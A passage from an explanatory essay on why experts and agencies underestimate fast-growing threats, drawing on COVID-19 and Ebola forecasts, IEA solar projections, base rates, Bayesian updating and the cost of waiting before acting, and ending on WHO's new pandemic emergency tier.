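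This is good evidence of overconfidence but poor evidence of exponential growth bias. Britain was already in lockdown in April, so the total for the year depended on when restrictions would end, how people would behave and how bad the winter would be, none of which could be extrapolated from the spring curve. The experts were also volunteers recruited through social media, and giving a single best guess first may have made their ranges too narrow. Forecasters of the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to overestimate instead. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37 per cent of published predictions were between 50 and 150 per cent of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case scenarios it covered still predicted more deaths than occurred.

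Forecasts for the following week are a better test, because an epidemic's growth rate has less time to change. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed about 19 American infectious disease modellers at a time, in 13 surveys between February and May 2020. Early each week, the modellers predicted how many confirmed US cases there would be by Sunday. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast was on average 51 per cent too low.

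A forecast would miss by that much if it assumed cases doubled every six days when they actually doubled every three. Cases would quadruple in six days, while the forecast would show them only doubling. But we can't tell from the miss alone whether the modellers misjudged the growth or had bad inputs. American testing was still expanding in those weeks, which made confirmed cases hard to predict.

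The modellers' forecasts for the whole year suggest that they expected faster than linear growth. In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, their combined forecast gave a 66 per cent chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and nearly even odds of more than 250,000. The recorded total was 336,802. A computational model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

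In the remaining nine surveys, the average miss in the weekly forecasts was only 2.5 per cent. McAndrew and Reich link the improvement to the weekly feedback on past predictions that they sent the modellers from 9 March. This is plausible, but US growth was also slowing by April, which made forecasting easier, and high and low misses partly cancel in an average. The fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, still badly underestimated cases. According to Recchia and colleagues, its reported 80 per cent range for 22 March was about 7,000 to 24,000 cases, but the count reached 33,404. By 29 March the count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 modellers had considered possible.

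McAndrew and Reich nevertheless found that the group's 90 per cent range contained the outcome in all 13 surveys. They averaged the modellers' probabilities, which preserves disagreement, so one modeller's high estimate widens the group's range. Individuals did much worse. In each of the first five surveys, the typical modeller scored below a forecast that gave equal probability to every value between the group's lowest and highest answers.

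Expert judgement can still add information that a model lacks. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two COVID-19 studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom. In both, people generally forecast cases better than the models did, but the models' combined forecasts were better for deaths. One likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which is easier to model, while case numbers also respond to news and policy that a model may not include.

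### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

An organisation can underestimate compounding growth even if all its staff understand it, because its rules for making projections may leave out whatever drives the growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has done this repeatedly with solar power. Through much of the 2010s, the main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* showed the world installing roughly the same amount of solar capacity every year, while actual installations kept multiplying.

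The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook 2010 projected that total solar photovoltaic capacity would reach 180 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. It reached that level around the beginning of 2015. The 2012 edition projected growth from 67 GW in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035, or about 22 GW a year, even though the world had installed roughly 30 GW in 2011 alone. Capacity passed 600 GW around the end of 2019, more than 15 years early. The 2017 edition projected that installations would average a little over 70 GW a year until 2040, about the same as in 2016. They were close to 100 GW in 2017 and more than 200 GW in 2022.

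The IEA tells its critics that these projections were scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario, called New Policies and later Stated Policies, shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced. If a country's subsidies end in three years and it has announced nothing further, the scenario can't assume that the country will extend them.

Holding policy fixed is a reasonable way to show governments where their present plans lead, but it predictably underestimates growth when growth changes policy. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of total installed capacity. Cheaper panels make it easier for governments to set higher targets, which leads to more installations and still lower prices. A fixed-policy scenario leaves out those higher targets and the growth that follows from them, so each edition could apply the rule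 correctly and the series would still be too low year after year.

The IEA's defence is therefore stronger for any single edition than for the whole series. A scenario isn't wrong just because governments later change their policies. But many readers use the main scenario as a forecast, and after several misses in the same direction, they needed to know how far off it usually was.

Later editions projected much faster growth, but their projections were still too low. The 2023 edition projected that yearly solar installations under stated policies would rise from about 220 GW in 2022 to about 500 GW in 2030, but actual installations passed 500 GW in 2024. The 2025 edition kept the Stated Policies Scenario and brought back a more restrictive one, Current Policies, in which yearly solar installations stay close to their 2024 level until 2035.

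There is more reason to expect a slowdown this time, even though the new flat projection looks like the old mistake. In October 2025 the IEA's separate renewables report, which does make forecasts, cut expected growth in renewable capacity to 2030 by about 5 per cent, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. The earlier misses are still a good reason to doubt the new projection, though a flat projection will eventually be right.

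## Judging a new threat by earlier ones that faded

Experts rarely have enough data in the first weeks of a new threat to make a reliable projection, so they compare it with threats they already know. In early 2020, many American experts compared COVID-19 with outbreaks that had never taken hold in the United States, while British planners used influenza as their model. Both comparisons were reasonable at first, but the experts and planners relied on them for too long.

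### Base rates, reference classes and anchoring

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. When Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year was 3 per cent, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes the briefing (Hallett, 2024). A 3 per cent yearly chance means the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent.

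The rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases to which someone compares the new one. Suppose that in January 2020 an official was estimating the chance that the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan would become a pandemic. One class is every outbreak that WHO verifies. If WHO verifies about two a week, as in the 2026 figures, and three become pandemics each century, the rate is roughly 1 in 3,300, or 0.03 per cent.

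A much narrower class is dangerous new coronaviruses, of which there had been two. SARS infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. MERS has infected about 2,500 since 2012 and killed 866. Neither caused a pandemic, but two cases are too few to justify putting the chance that the next one would cause a pandemic close to zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a chance of 1 in 4. That is probably too high, because the rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible.

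Anchoring means staying too close to a starting estimate when new evidence arrives. In March 2020, SAGE was slow to give up its estimate of a long doubling time. This looks like anchoring, although poor data contributed.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem gives the correct size of the change. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

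The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the cluster will become a pandemic than if it won't. A starting probability, or prior, of 2 per cent equals odds of 2/98, or 0.0204. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the odds to 1.02 and the probability to about 51 per cent.

Now suppose an agency underweights the same evidence, multiplying its odds by the square root of 50, about 7.1, instead of by 50. The odds rise to 0.144, a probability of about 13 per cent. This is more than six times its earlier estimate, so its staff may well believe they have responded strongly.

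| Starting point | Prior | Evidence at full weight (× 50) | Evidence at square-root weight (× 7.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outbreak WHO verifies | 0.03% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Middle figure, for illustration | 2% | 51% | 13% |
| New coronaviruses, by Laplace's rule | 25% | 94% | 70% |

Choosing the reference class matters at least as much as weighing the evidence. An agency that starts from all verified outbreaks and then weighs the evidence perfectly still ends at 1.5 per cent. But an unknown coronavirus that causes pneumonia is not a typical verified outbreak. An analyst can allow for those features by choosing a narrower class or by treating them as evidence, but doing both would count the same facts twice.

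### Evidence available in January 2020

On 13 January 2020, Thailand reported the first COVID-19 case outside China, when Wuhan had reported only 41. If the virus had infected just a few dozen people, one of them was unlikely to have boarded an international flight. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College used this reasoning to estimate the number of infections in Wuhan, as Ferguson (2023) explains in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*. They used passenger numbers and the city's population to calculate the probability that an infected resident would fly abroad, then divided the number of exported cases by that probability.

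The group estimated from three exported cases that Wuhan had about 1,700 cases by 12 January, with a range of 400 to 4,500, and from seven that it had about 4,000 by 18 January. China's own count, published a month later, was 6,174 people with symptoms by 20 January. The group published its first estimate on 17 January, so anyone following the outbreak could see that the official figure at the time was probably far too low.

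More evidence followed within a week. On 20 January China disclosed that 14 health workers had caught the virus. On 23 January Imperial told the British government and WHO that the reproduction number was above 1 under every reasonable assumption, and most likely between 2 and 3.

Multiplying all these findings together would be wrong, because they are not all independent. Imperial calculated the reproduction number from its own estimates of the outbreak's size, which came from the exported cases, so an error in the travel data would have affected all of them. The health workers' infections came from hospital reports and are closer to independent evidence. Suppose that two findings are each seven times likelier if a pandemic is coming. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 49. If the second restates the first, the ratio is 7, and a prior of 2 per cent rises to only about 13 per cent,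 the same result the agency got by taking the square root. An agency can therefore be right to discount findings heavily, but only after checking where they came from.

This evidence was also limited because exported cases and infected health workers mainly show that a virus spreads between people, as SARS and MERS did. Whether health officials could stop this virus as they had stopped SARS depended on how many infections were mild or symptomless. The estimates of the outbreak's size implied many undetected infections, and Ferguson inferred from this that the disease probably ranged from very severe to symptomless. A shortage of tests could have explained part of the gap between estimated and detected infections, but the gap was an early sign that SARS might be the wrong model.

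### Why SARS and MERS reassured American experts

On 24 January 2020, William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, predicted that the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon" compared with influenza. On 2 March, Paul Offit, who led the development of a rotavirus vaccine, said he couldn't imagine it doing even a tenth of the damage influenza does in the United States each year. Both remarks appear in KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*. Influenza kills up to 61,000 Americans in a year, so a tenth would be about 6,000 deaths. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than fifty times as many as that.

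Several experts later blamed a run of good luck for early misjudgments of COVID-19. In twenty years the United States had come through SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika, the 2009 influenza pandemic and two strains of bird flu without a disaster. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University who admits he also underestimated the virus at first, recalled "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". These examples come from KFF Health News, which chose them after the outcome was known, so they show how some prominent experts reasoned but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

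Seven good outcomes in a row are less reassuring than they seem, because Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 9 chance that the next one will be bad. The good outcomes also happened for different reasons. The 2009 virus spread around the world but turned out to be mild, whereas SARS was severe but health officials contained it. Someone who groups both together as alarms that came to nothing can't tell whether a new virus is likely to be mild, easy to contain, or neither.

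Howard Markel, a medical historian at the University of Michigan, said that earlier coronaviruses "kind of burn themselves out in warm weather". Ferguson describes the end of SARS differently in an earlier *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), which covers planning before the pandemic. He says patients became so ill that doctors could find and isolate nearly all of them. Patients also shed little virus early in the infection, and an average of about eight days passed between one infection and the next, which gave contact tracers time to work. Even so, mainland China needed an enormous national effort to contain it. If this account is right, strict controls ended SARS, and an expert who thinks it simply faded will see less need for such controls against a new virus.

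A simple calculation shows why a virus that spreads before symptoms is so much harder to stop. Let θ be the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, or none yet. If officials isolate everyone at the first symptom and prevent all infections after that, the reproduction number falls from R to

R × θ

Let R be the average number of people each case infects, and θ the share of those infections that occur before or without symptoms. Isolating people once they have symptoms can shrink an epidemic only if R × θ is below 1. With an R of 2.5, θ has to be below 40 per cent, and lower still in practice because isolation is never perfect. For SARS, θ was well below this limit. According to KFF Health News, doctors who reasoned from SARS and MERS believed that telling sick people to stay at home would contain the new virus too.

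Some experts worried much earlier. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University, who began writing about the virus on 20 January, had led a 2018 project on the features that let a virus cause a pandemic. These included efficient spread between people, transmission through the respiratory tract, a population without immunity and no treatment or vaccine. He could therefore compare the new virus with others that behaved similarly instead of with others in its family. But SARS also had most of these features, so no one could have known from the list alone that the new virus would escape control.

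### What the defenders of base rates got right

Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in 2020, refuses to criticise scientists who thought in January that the virus would turn out like SARS or MERS. He calls it "a reasonable assumption" on the information they had, and asks what the public would have done if told to close the country over three or four cases. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins who was worried from the beginning, similarly points out that most small outbreaks abroad never become global threats.

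The base rate is the right starting point. If 2 per cent of disease clusters become pandemics, an agency that announces a pandemic every time will be wrong in 49 cases out of 50. Hallett warns that groundless alarms make people cynical about later, more serious ones.

Fauci's defence is much weaker for late February and March, because the evidence had changed by then. Offit spoke seven weeks after Thailand reported its first case. By then Wuhan had been through a large epidemic, and more than 1,700 Chinese health workers had caught the virus. It was sensible to start by expecting another SARS, but people who still expected one had not revised that expectation enough. They had also based it on outbreaks that could be stopped by isolating patients.

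Agencies could still prepare for a threat they thought unlikely. Fauci's institute began work on a vaccine in mid-January, knowing that the outbreak might end before anyone needed it.

### What Britain took from influenza

Britain's official risk assessment contained two scenarios for a new infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while an emerging disease other than influenza would kill 200 and make about 2,000 ill. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, although the expert committee advising them had said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. The assessment had no scenario for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023.

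Planners expected contact tracing to stop the outbreak in the smaller scenario. For influenza, the government judged in its 2011 strategy that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Ferguson, who had advised on pandemic planning since 2005, cannot recall any discussion with British or American policymakers before 2020 of holding a pandemic's reproduction number below 1 for many months. When COVID-19 became too widespread for case-by-case tracing, the only remaining plan was to manage the casualties.

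Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, objects to the popular summary that Britain prepared for flu, not COVID. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, he points out that MERS calls for a different approach from SARS, although both are coronaviruses, and that Britain never planned to treat every influenza pandemic as mild. Hancock similarly told the inquiry that giving up on prevention was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in criticising a strategy he inherited, but he had also been responsible for it for 18 months before the pandemic. Both arguments imply that a coronavirus plan would also have failed if planners had assumed the virus could not be stopped.

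Influenza was a better guide than SARS to symptomless spread. Hallett lists widespread symptomless infection for all the influenza pandemics since 1918, but not for SARS. The article *COVID*, by someone who saw the confidential planning assumptions of February 2020, reports a worst case in which 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and only half of those people had symptoms. In its models for SAGE from February, Imperial assumed that a third of infected people had no symptoms and that they were two-thirds as infectious as the others. Later research put the share without symptoms at 35 per cent, but found these people considerably less infectious than Imperial had assumed.

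So British modellers had a more realistic idea of how the virus spread than the Americans who relied on SARS. But spread by people without symptoms also seemed to confirm the influenza planners' belief that containment was hopeless, which made large-scale testing and tracing look less worthwhile.

### Two examples of slow updating

Virologists at Public Health England still had doubts about symptomless spread on 2 April, ten days after the lockdown was announced. In *Are asymptomatic people with COVID-19 infectious?*, Singanayagam and Zambon (2020) reviewed the evidence and found a weakness in each study. Five Chinese studies of family clusters, for example, assumed that relatives had not caught the virus elsewhere. They concluded that some symptomless spread was possible, but that its scale "remains uncertain".

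Most of the criticisms are fair, but weak findings can add up to a strong case if their weaknesses differ. Two modelling studies had found that people developed symptoms only 4 to 5 days after the person who infected them did. The incubation period was longer, with a median of 5.1 days in one estimate, so many people must have caught the virus from someone who did not yet feel ill. Separately, patients carried the most virus around the time their symptoms began, which suggested that they were shedding it beforehand.

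Asking whether each study proves on its own that the virus often spreads before symptoms misses how strong the evidence is when combined. Suppose the family clusters, the timing of symptoms and the virus levels are each only three times likelier if the virus does spread this way. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 27, which turns even odds into a probability of 96 per cent. They were not fully independent, because one timing study took its cases from published reports and the media, and may have included some of the same families. But even without the timing evidence, the ratio is 9 and the probability is 90 per cent.

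SAGE was also slow to accept an estimate of how deadly the virus was. On 10 February Imperial estimated that 0.8 to 0.9 per cent of all infected people in China were dying. It based this on tests of everyone, ill or not, on 12 flights that had taken foreigners home from Wuhan. The results suggested that official counts were finding only 1 infection in 19. For Britain, a death rate of about 0.9 per cent meant roughly 500,000 deaths in an unchecked epidemic, compared with 50,000 at 0.1 per cent.

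According to Ferguson, some members of SAGE and SPI-M-O questioned the estimate and whether to rely on a single group. In its statement of 17 February, SPI-M-O called the death rate difficult to estimate and gave no figure. SAGE did not adopt 1 per cent for planning until late February, at least 16 days after Imperial's report. SPI-M-O published a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent in March, after a second university had produced its own estimate.

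Ferguson is describing how his own work was received, but later studies of England's first wave found death rates of about 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, so his estimate was sound. His colleagues were also right to want a second estimate, which was only half of his. While they waited for it, they could have quoted his figure with a wide range.

### How Taiwan and South Korea used the same precedents

Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, and South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, during which it quarantined about 17,000 people. Both governments treated these outbreaks as a warning of what a new coronavirus could do if nobody stopped it. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, within a day of the United States. On 27 January, South Korean health officials asked companies to develop tests. The officials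 approved the first test on 4 February, shortly before the US CDC sent out its faulty kits.

South Korea and Taiwan could move quickly because they had prepared beforehand. Hallett describes how South Korea responded to MERS by adding isolation beds and creating a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. Taiwan could trace potentially exposed people within days and require them to quarantine. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* also lists Singapore among the countries that had made such plans.

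Britain had a chance to copy South Korea's response to MERS. In 2016 British health officials simulated a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, and participants asked how South Korea had managed the real one. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it did not complete either of these two.

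SARS was an imperfect model in Asia too, because COVID-19 spreads before symptoms appear and SARS rarely did. But quarantining everyone exposed works against both viruses, since officials don't wait for people to fall ill. Taiwan could therefore choose effective measures even if it was partly wrong about the virus, while Americans who expected it to fade had no such margin for error.

The countries differed in other ways that make the comparison less clear. Taiwan's government had political reasons to distrust reassurances from Beijing. South Korea had changed its laws after MERS to let contact tracers use phone and bank card records, which many Europeans would have resisted. People in both places were used to wearing masks. Most of Britain's early infections came from Italy, Spain and France, so checks on flights from Wuhan would have missed them.

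China suffered more from SARS than any other country and invested heavily in surveillance afterwards, but its officials still denied at first that the new virus was spreading between people, so remembering SARS was evidently not enough. The comparison is stronger evidence for having laboratories, contact tracers and quarantine rules ready before an outbreak than for relying on memory, because an agency with those can act while still unsure which earlier disease the new one resembles.

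## Waiting for proof before recommending costly action

An agency that has measured a new threat and compared it with earlier ones still has only a probability, and must decide whether it is high enough to recommend something expensive, such as closing schools or declaring an international emergency. Many agencies prefer to wait for better evidence. That can be the right choice, but when a threat doubles quickly, waiting is much more harmful than it looks.

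### The action threshold, with and without growth

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a harm that costs H. If the probability that the threat is real is p, doing nothing costs p × H on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > C/H

The action threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the cost of the harm. If the measure costs £10 billion and the harm would cost £200 billion, the threshold is 5 per cent. At a probability just above that, the measure is worth recommending even though it will turn out to be unnecessary about 19 times in 20.

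The rule treats the choice as now or never, but an agency can usually wait and learn more. Suppose that after w days it will know for certain whether the threat is real, and that controlling a real threat will by then cost k times as much. If the cost of control is proportional to the number of infections, k = 2^(w/T). Acting now costs C either way. Waiting costs nothing if the threat isn't real and k × C if it is, which averages p × k × C. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

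p > 1/k

COVID-19 took roughly nine days to get from infection to hospital. With a wait that long, k is 8 and the threshold is 12.5 per cent if infections double every 3 days. If they double every 6 days, k is 2.8 and the threshold is about 35 per cent. Faster growth lowers the threshold, but both figures are higher than the 5 per cent in the first example because waiting might save the whole cost of an unnecessary measure.

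An agency that believes the doubling time is 6 days when it is really 3 will wrongly decide to wait at any probability between 12.5 and 35 per cent. At 25 per cent, for example, waiting with a 6-day doubling time costs 0.25 × 2.8 × C on average, or about 0.7C, so it seems to save 30 per cent compared with acting now. With a 3-day doubling time, waiting costs 2C on average, twice as much as acting now. Checking the agency's arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

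These thresholds are illustrative and depend on three assumptions. The first is that waiting will settle the question. If the agency is still unsure after nine days, it faces the same decision again at up to eight times the cost, so imperfect evidence makes waiting less attractive than the formula implies.

The second assumption is that control will still be possible after waiting. If waiting brings a one-in-ten chance of losing control altogether, and an uncontrolled epidemic costs 20 times as much as early control, the thresholds fall to 11 and 22 per cent.

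The third assumption, that cost is proportional to size, holds for contact tracing and hospital treatment, where each extra case means extra work. A lockdown, however, costs about the same per day whether a city has a hundred infections or eight hundred, and a late one costs more mainly because it has to last longer. In London in 2020, hospital admissions took 11.5 days to halve, so reversing three extra doublings would take about 35 days. If an early lockdown needs 60 days, a late one needs 95, and k is only 1.6. But a government can lift a lockdown after nine days if the threat proves false, so starting early doesn't risk the full 60 days.

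| What the calculation assumes about a nine-day wait | Threshold, T = 3 days | Threshold, T = 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of control proportional to infections | 12.5% | 35% |
| Same, with a 1 in 10 chance of losing control | 11% | 22% |
| 60-day lockdown that nobody can end early | 63% | 78% |
| 60-day lockdown that ends after 9 days if the threat is false | 21% | 34% |

The lockdown rows include only the cost of the restrictions. Including the illnesses and deaths caused by imposing them late would lower both thresholds. The thresholds in the table depend heavily on whether officials can reverse a measure. Overestimating the doubling time makes waiting look better under all four sets of assumptions.

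### Ebola in 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola was causing a series of unexplained deaths in Guinea. It declared a PHEIC on 8 August, 138 days later, when nearly 1,000 people had died. *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015), an Associated Press investigation based on WHO's internal documents, describes what WHO staff told one another between those dates.

The warnings began almost immediately. On 25 March, WHO's Africa director received a memo describing deaths among health workers and reports of infections from Liberia and Sierra Leone. In mid-April, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Pierre Formenty, one of WHO's leading Ebola specialists, found patients all over Guinea's capital with no known link to other cases and concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

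WHO was much calmer in public. The medical aid group Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was treating patients in Guinea, warned that the epidemic was getting out of control, and WHO contradicted the warning. In early April a WHO spokesman told reporters that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

On 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she and several colleagues advised Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, that even calling a committee to discuss an emergency "could be seen as a hostile act". WHO declared an emergency 65 days after the proposal from Africa.

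Slow growth can't justify that wait. Deaths rose from at least 100 in mid-April to nearly 1,000 on 8 August, doubling about every five weeks on average. At that rate, an epidemic grows almost fourfold in 65 days, which gives a threshold of about 27 per cent. The estimate is rough, because growth was uneven and Guinea's health ministry was sharing only confirmed cases. But by early June the outbreak had already reached three countries and was overtaking the largest one on record, which had infected 425 people in Uganda in 2000. The probability that it needed a large international response was surely well above 27 per cent.

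The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts that WHO appointed at its governing board's request, reached a similar verdict, calling the delays "significant and unjustifiable". It found that warnings from experienced field staff either didn't reach senior leaders or didn't convince them. Previous Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained, which encouraged people to expect the same again. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments, and critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009. It was also short of staff, after its outbreak department shrank by about a fifth in 2013.

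According to CTV News, a WHO spokeswoman denied that politics played any part and said people had misread the leaked documents. The denial is hard to reconcile with the review, which lists concerns about challenging governments among the causes of the delay.

But the officials who argued for waiting had a serious reason. Briand told the Associated Press that for a developing country, an emergency declaration is "sort of a death warrant". Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said the declaration had prompted other countries to restrict travel when it should have prompted them to send help. The review confirms that more than 40 countries went beyond WHO's recommendations and significantly interfered with international traffic, and the affected countries then had trouble getting staff and supplies.

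These harms were real, and an estimate of C has to include them. But waiting could avoid them only if the epidemic faded without a declaration. Once it had become too large to ignore, the affected countries suffered the travel bans anyway, with a bigger epidemic to fight. Help also came after the declaration, including up to 3,000 American troops and more than 400 Cuban health workers. Cheng and Satter put deaths by March 2015 at more than 10,000, though nobody can say how many of them an alarm in June would have prevented.

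### The emergency declaration of January 2020

In January 2020 WHO took eight days to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), compared with more than two months in 2014. Its Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the director-general, met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether COVID-19 was a PHEIC. On the second day, China locked down Wuhan, having reported 830 cases and 25 deaths nationwide. The committee met again the following week and recommended a declaration, which the director-general made on 30 January. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

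A later inquiry, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2023), concludes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also criticizes WHO's advice in the preceding weeks. WHO had warned that the virus might be spreading between people, but based its advice on the balance of existing evidence. The panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume such spread until there was evidence against it.

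A balance-of-evidence rule sets a threshold of 50 per cent. The formula gives that threshold, 1/k, only when k is 2, so the rule is right only if proof arrives within a single doubling time. Proof took much longer than that, since WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December and Chinese experts did not confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January. The panel attributes part of the delay to the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these alarms, which it considers a conservative instrument that holds back rapid action.

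Infections that double every three days grow about sixfold in eight days, so the delay could have done serious harm. But most governments did little even after the declaration, and the panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". The committee had said on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and promote social distancing. Only a minority introduced comprehensive measures, and only a handful of those did so before they had a confirmed case.

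The panel accepted, when presenting its findings in May 2021, that an earlier declaration might not have changed the outcome, given how little countries did (Medical Xpress, 2021). The length of the two delays supports this, since WHO lost eight days before it made the declaration, and many governments then waited about six weeks to act, until WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March.

The timing is weak evidence that governments respond to the word "pandemic" and ignore the term PHEIC, because much else had changed by March. WHO was counting 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and hospitals in some of them were filling up. Governments may have been reacting to those hospitals rather than to the word.

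According to the Independent Panel, many governments didn't appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and without certainty about the consequences, waiting "seemed a less costly and less consequential choice". In the formula above, this is the error of leaving out growth, which sets k at 1 and makes the threshold 100 per cent. A government that makes this error will always prefer to wait for proof, however likely the threat is.

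### The precautionary argument and its critics

People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. In *The Leadership Failure That Will Cost Us Everything*, an essay from the first months of the pandemic, the climate economist Wagner (2020) argues that delay not only raises the cost of the same policy but also puts a country on a different and possibly catastrophic path. In the terms used above, the main danger is losing control, which a calculation that only multiplies C by k leaves out. Wagner praises New Zealand and California's Santa Clara County for shutting down while they still had few cases.

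He also discusses former US vice-president Dick Cheney's "one-percent doctrine", which held that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Wagner objects that Cheney ignored probabilities but thinks the doctrine comes close to how governments should treat risks to a whole society. Under the simple rule, a 1 per cent threshold makes sense only if the harm costs at least a hundred times as much as the action. That may be true of stockpiling masks or starting work on a vaccine, but it is much less likely to be true of closing a country's schools and businesses. An agency that recommended closures at every 1 per cent risk would be wrong 99 times in 100.

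The Independent Panel's version of the principle is narrower and easier to defend. It applies only to new respiratory pathogens, and only to the assumption that they spread between people. Acting on this assumption in early January would mostly have meant protecting health workers, preparing tests and tracing contacts, all of which cost little compared with a lockdown.

The best-known warning against acting on poor data came from John Ioannidis, a Stanford University epidemiologist famous for his work on unreliable research. In an article for the health news site STAT on 17 March 2020, he called the pandemic a possible "evidence fiasco". Countries were testing mainly people with severe symptoms, so nobody knew how many had been infected or what share of them died. He thought the true death rate among infected people could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 per cent. If it was at the lower end, he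 argued, locking down the world might be irrational. He wanted governments to test random samples of the population, and he warned that nobody knew what months of lockdown would do to the economy, society and mental health.

Ioannidis was right that the data were poor. That same week, Britain's advisers were using a few hospital cases to estimate how fast the epidemic was growing, and random testing would have helped them. He also accepted that short lockdowns might be bearable and was more worried about long ones. His argument is strongest against restrictions with no end date, because their harm keeps growing while better data become available.

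The argument is much weaker as a reason to wait in mid-March. To illustrate how mild the epidemic might be, Ioannidis supposed that 1 per cent of Americans would catch the virus and 0.3 per cent of those would die, or about 10,000 people. That total is low mainly because he assumed so few infections. In the simplest model, an uncontrolled epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 keeps growing until 60 per cent of the population has been infected. At the same death rate, that would mean nearly 600,000 American deaths. He mentioned a scenario in which 60 per cent of the world caught the virus and more than 40 million people died, but said he did not believe in it. The United States recorded more than 330,000 deaths by the end of 2020, even with restrictions.

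Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied in STAT the next day that enough was already known to justify acting decisively. He and Ioannidis disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Ioannidis wanted evidence that restrictions would do more good than harm, while Lipsitch thought the spread of the virus and the strain on hospitals were evidence enough. Governments could do what both men wanted by imposing restrictions and using the time to collect better data. The last row of the table describes such a policy. At a 3-day doubling time, its threshold is a 21 per cent probability of a severe epidemic. Five weeks earlier, Imperial College had estimated a death rate of nearly 1 per cent, so by mid-March the probability was plainly above that threshold.

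Lockdowns deprive people of schooling, income and medical treatment for other diseases. Much of this damage appears later and is harder to count than deaths from the virus, so an agency that knows only about disease can easily set C too low. A strict precautionary principle gives no guidance when both acting and waiting could end in disaster. But some of the damage would occur without any official order, because frightened people stay at home by choice, and that part shouldn't be counted as harm from the restrictions.

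Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Independent Panel, thinks the argument about when to declare an emergency starts too late. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal of Failure’*, reports her view that by the time of a declaration, "we're already acting too late for so many people". Her example is mpox, a viral disease that spread for decades in poor African communities. By 2023 there were signs in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that cases were rising and that a new variant could spread through sex, but WHO did not declare its second mpox emergency until August 2024. Clark wants steady spending on local health care and surveillance. That spending is useful whether or not a particular outbreak grows, so it avoids much of the dilemma, though some outbreaks will still escape and force a decision about costly measures.

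### The "pandemic emergency" tier

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They added an alarm above the PHEIC called a pandemic emergency. The definition is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

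- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

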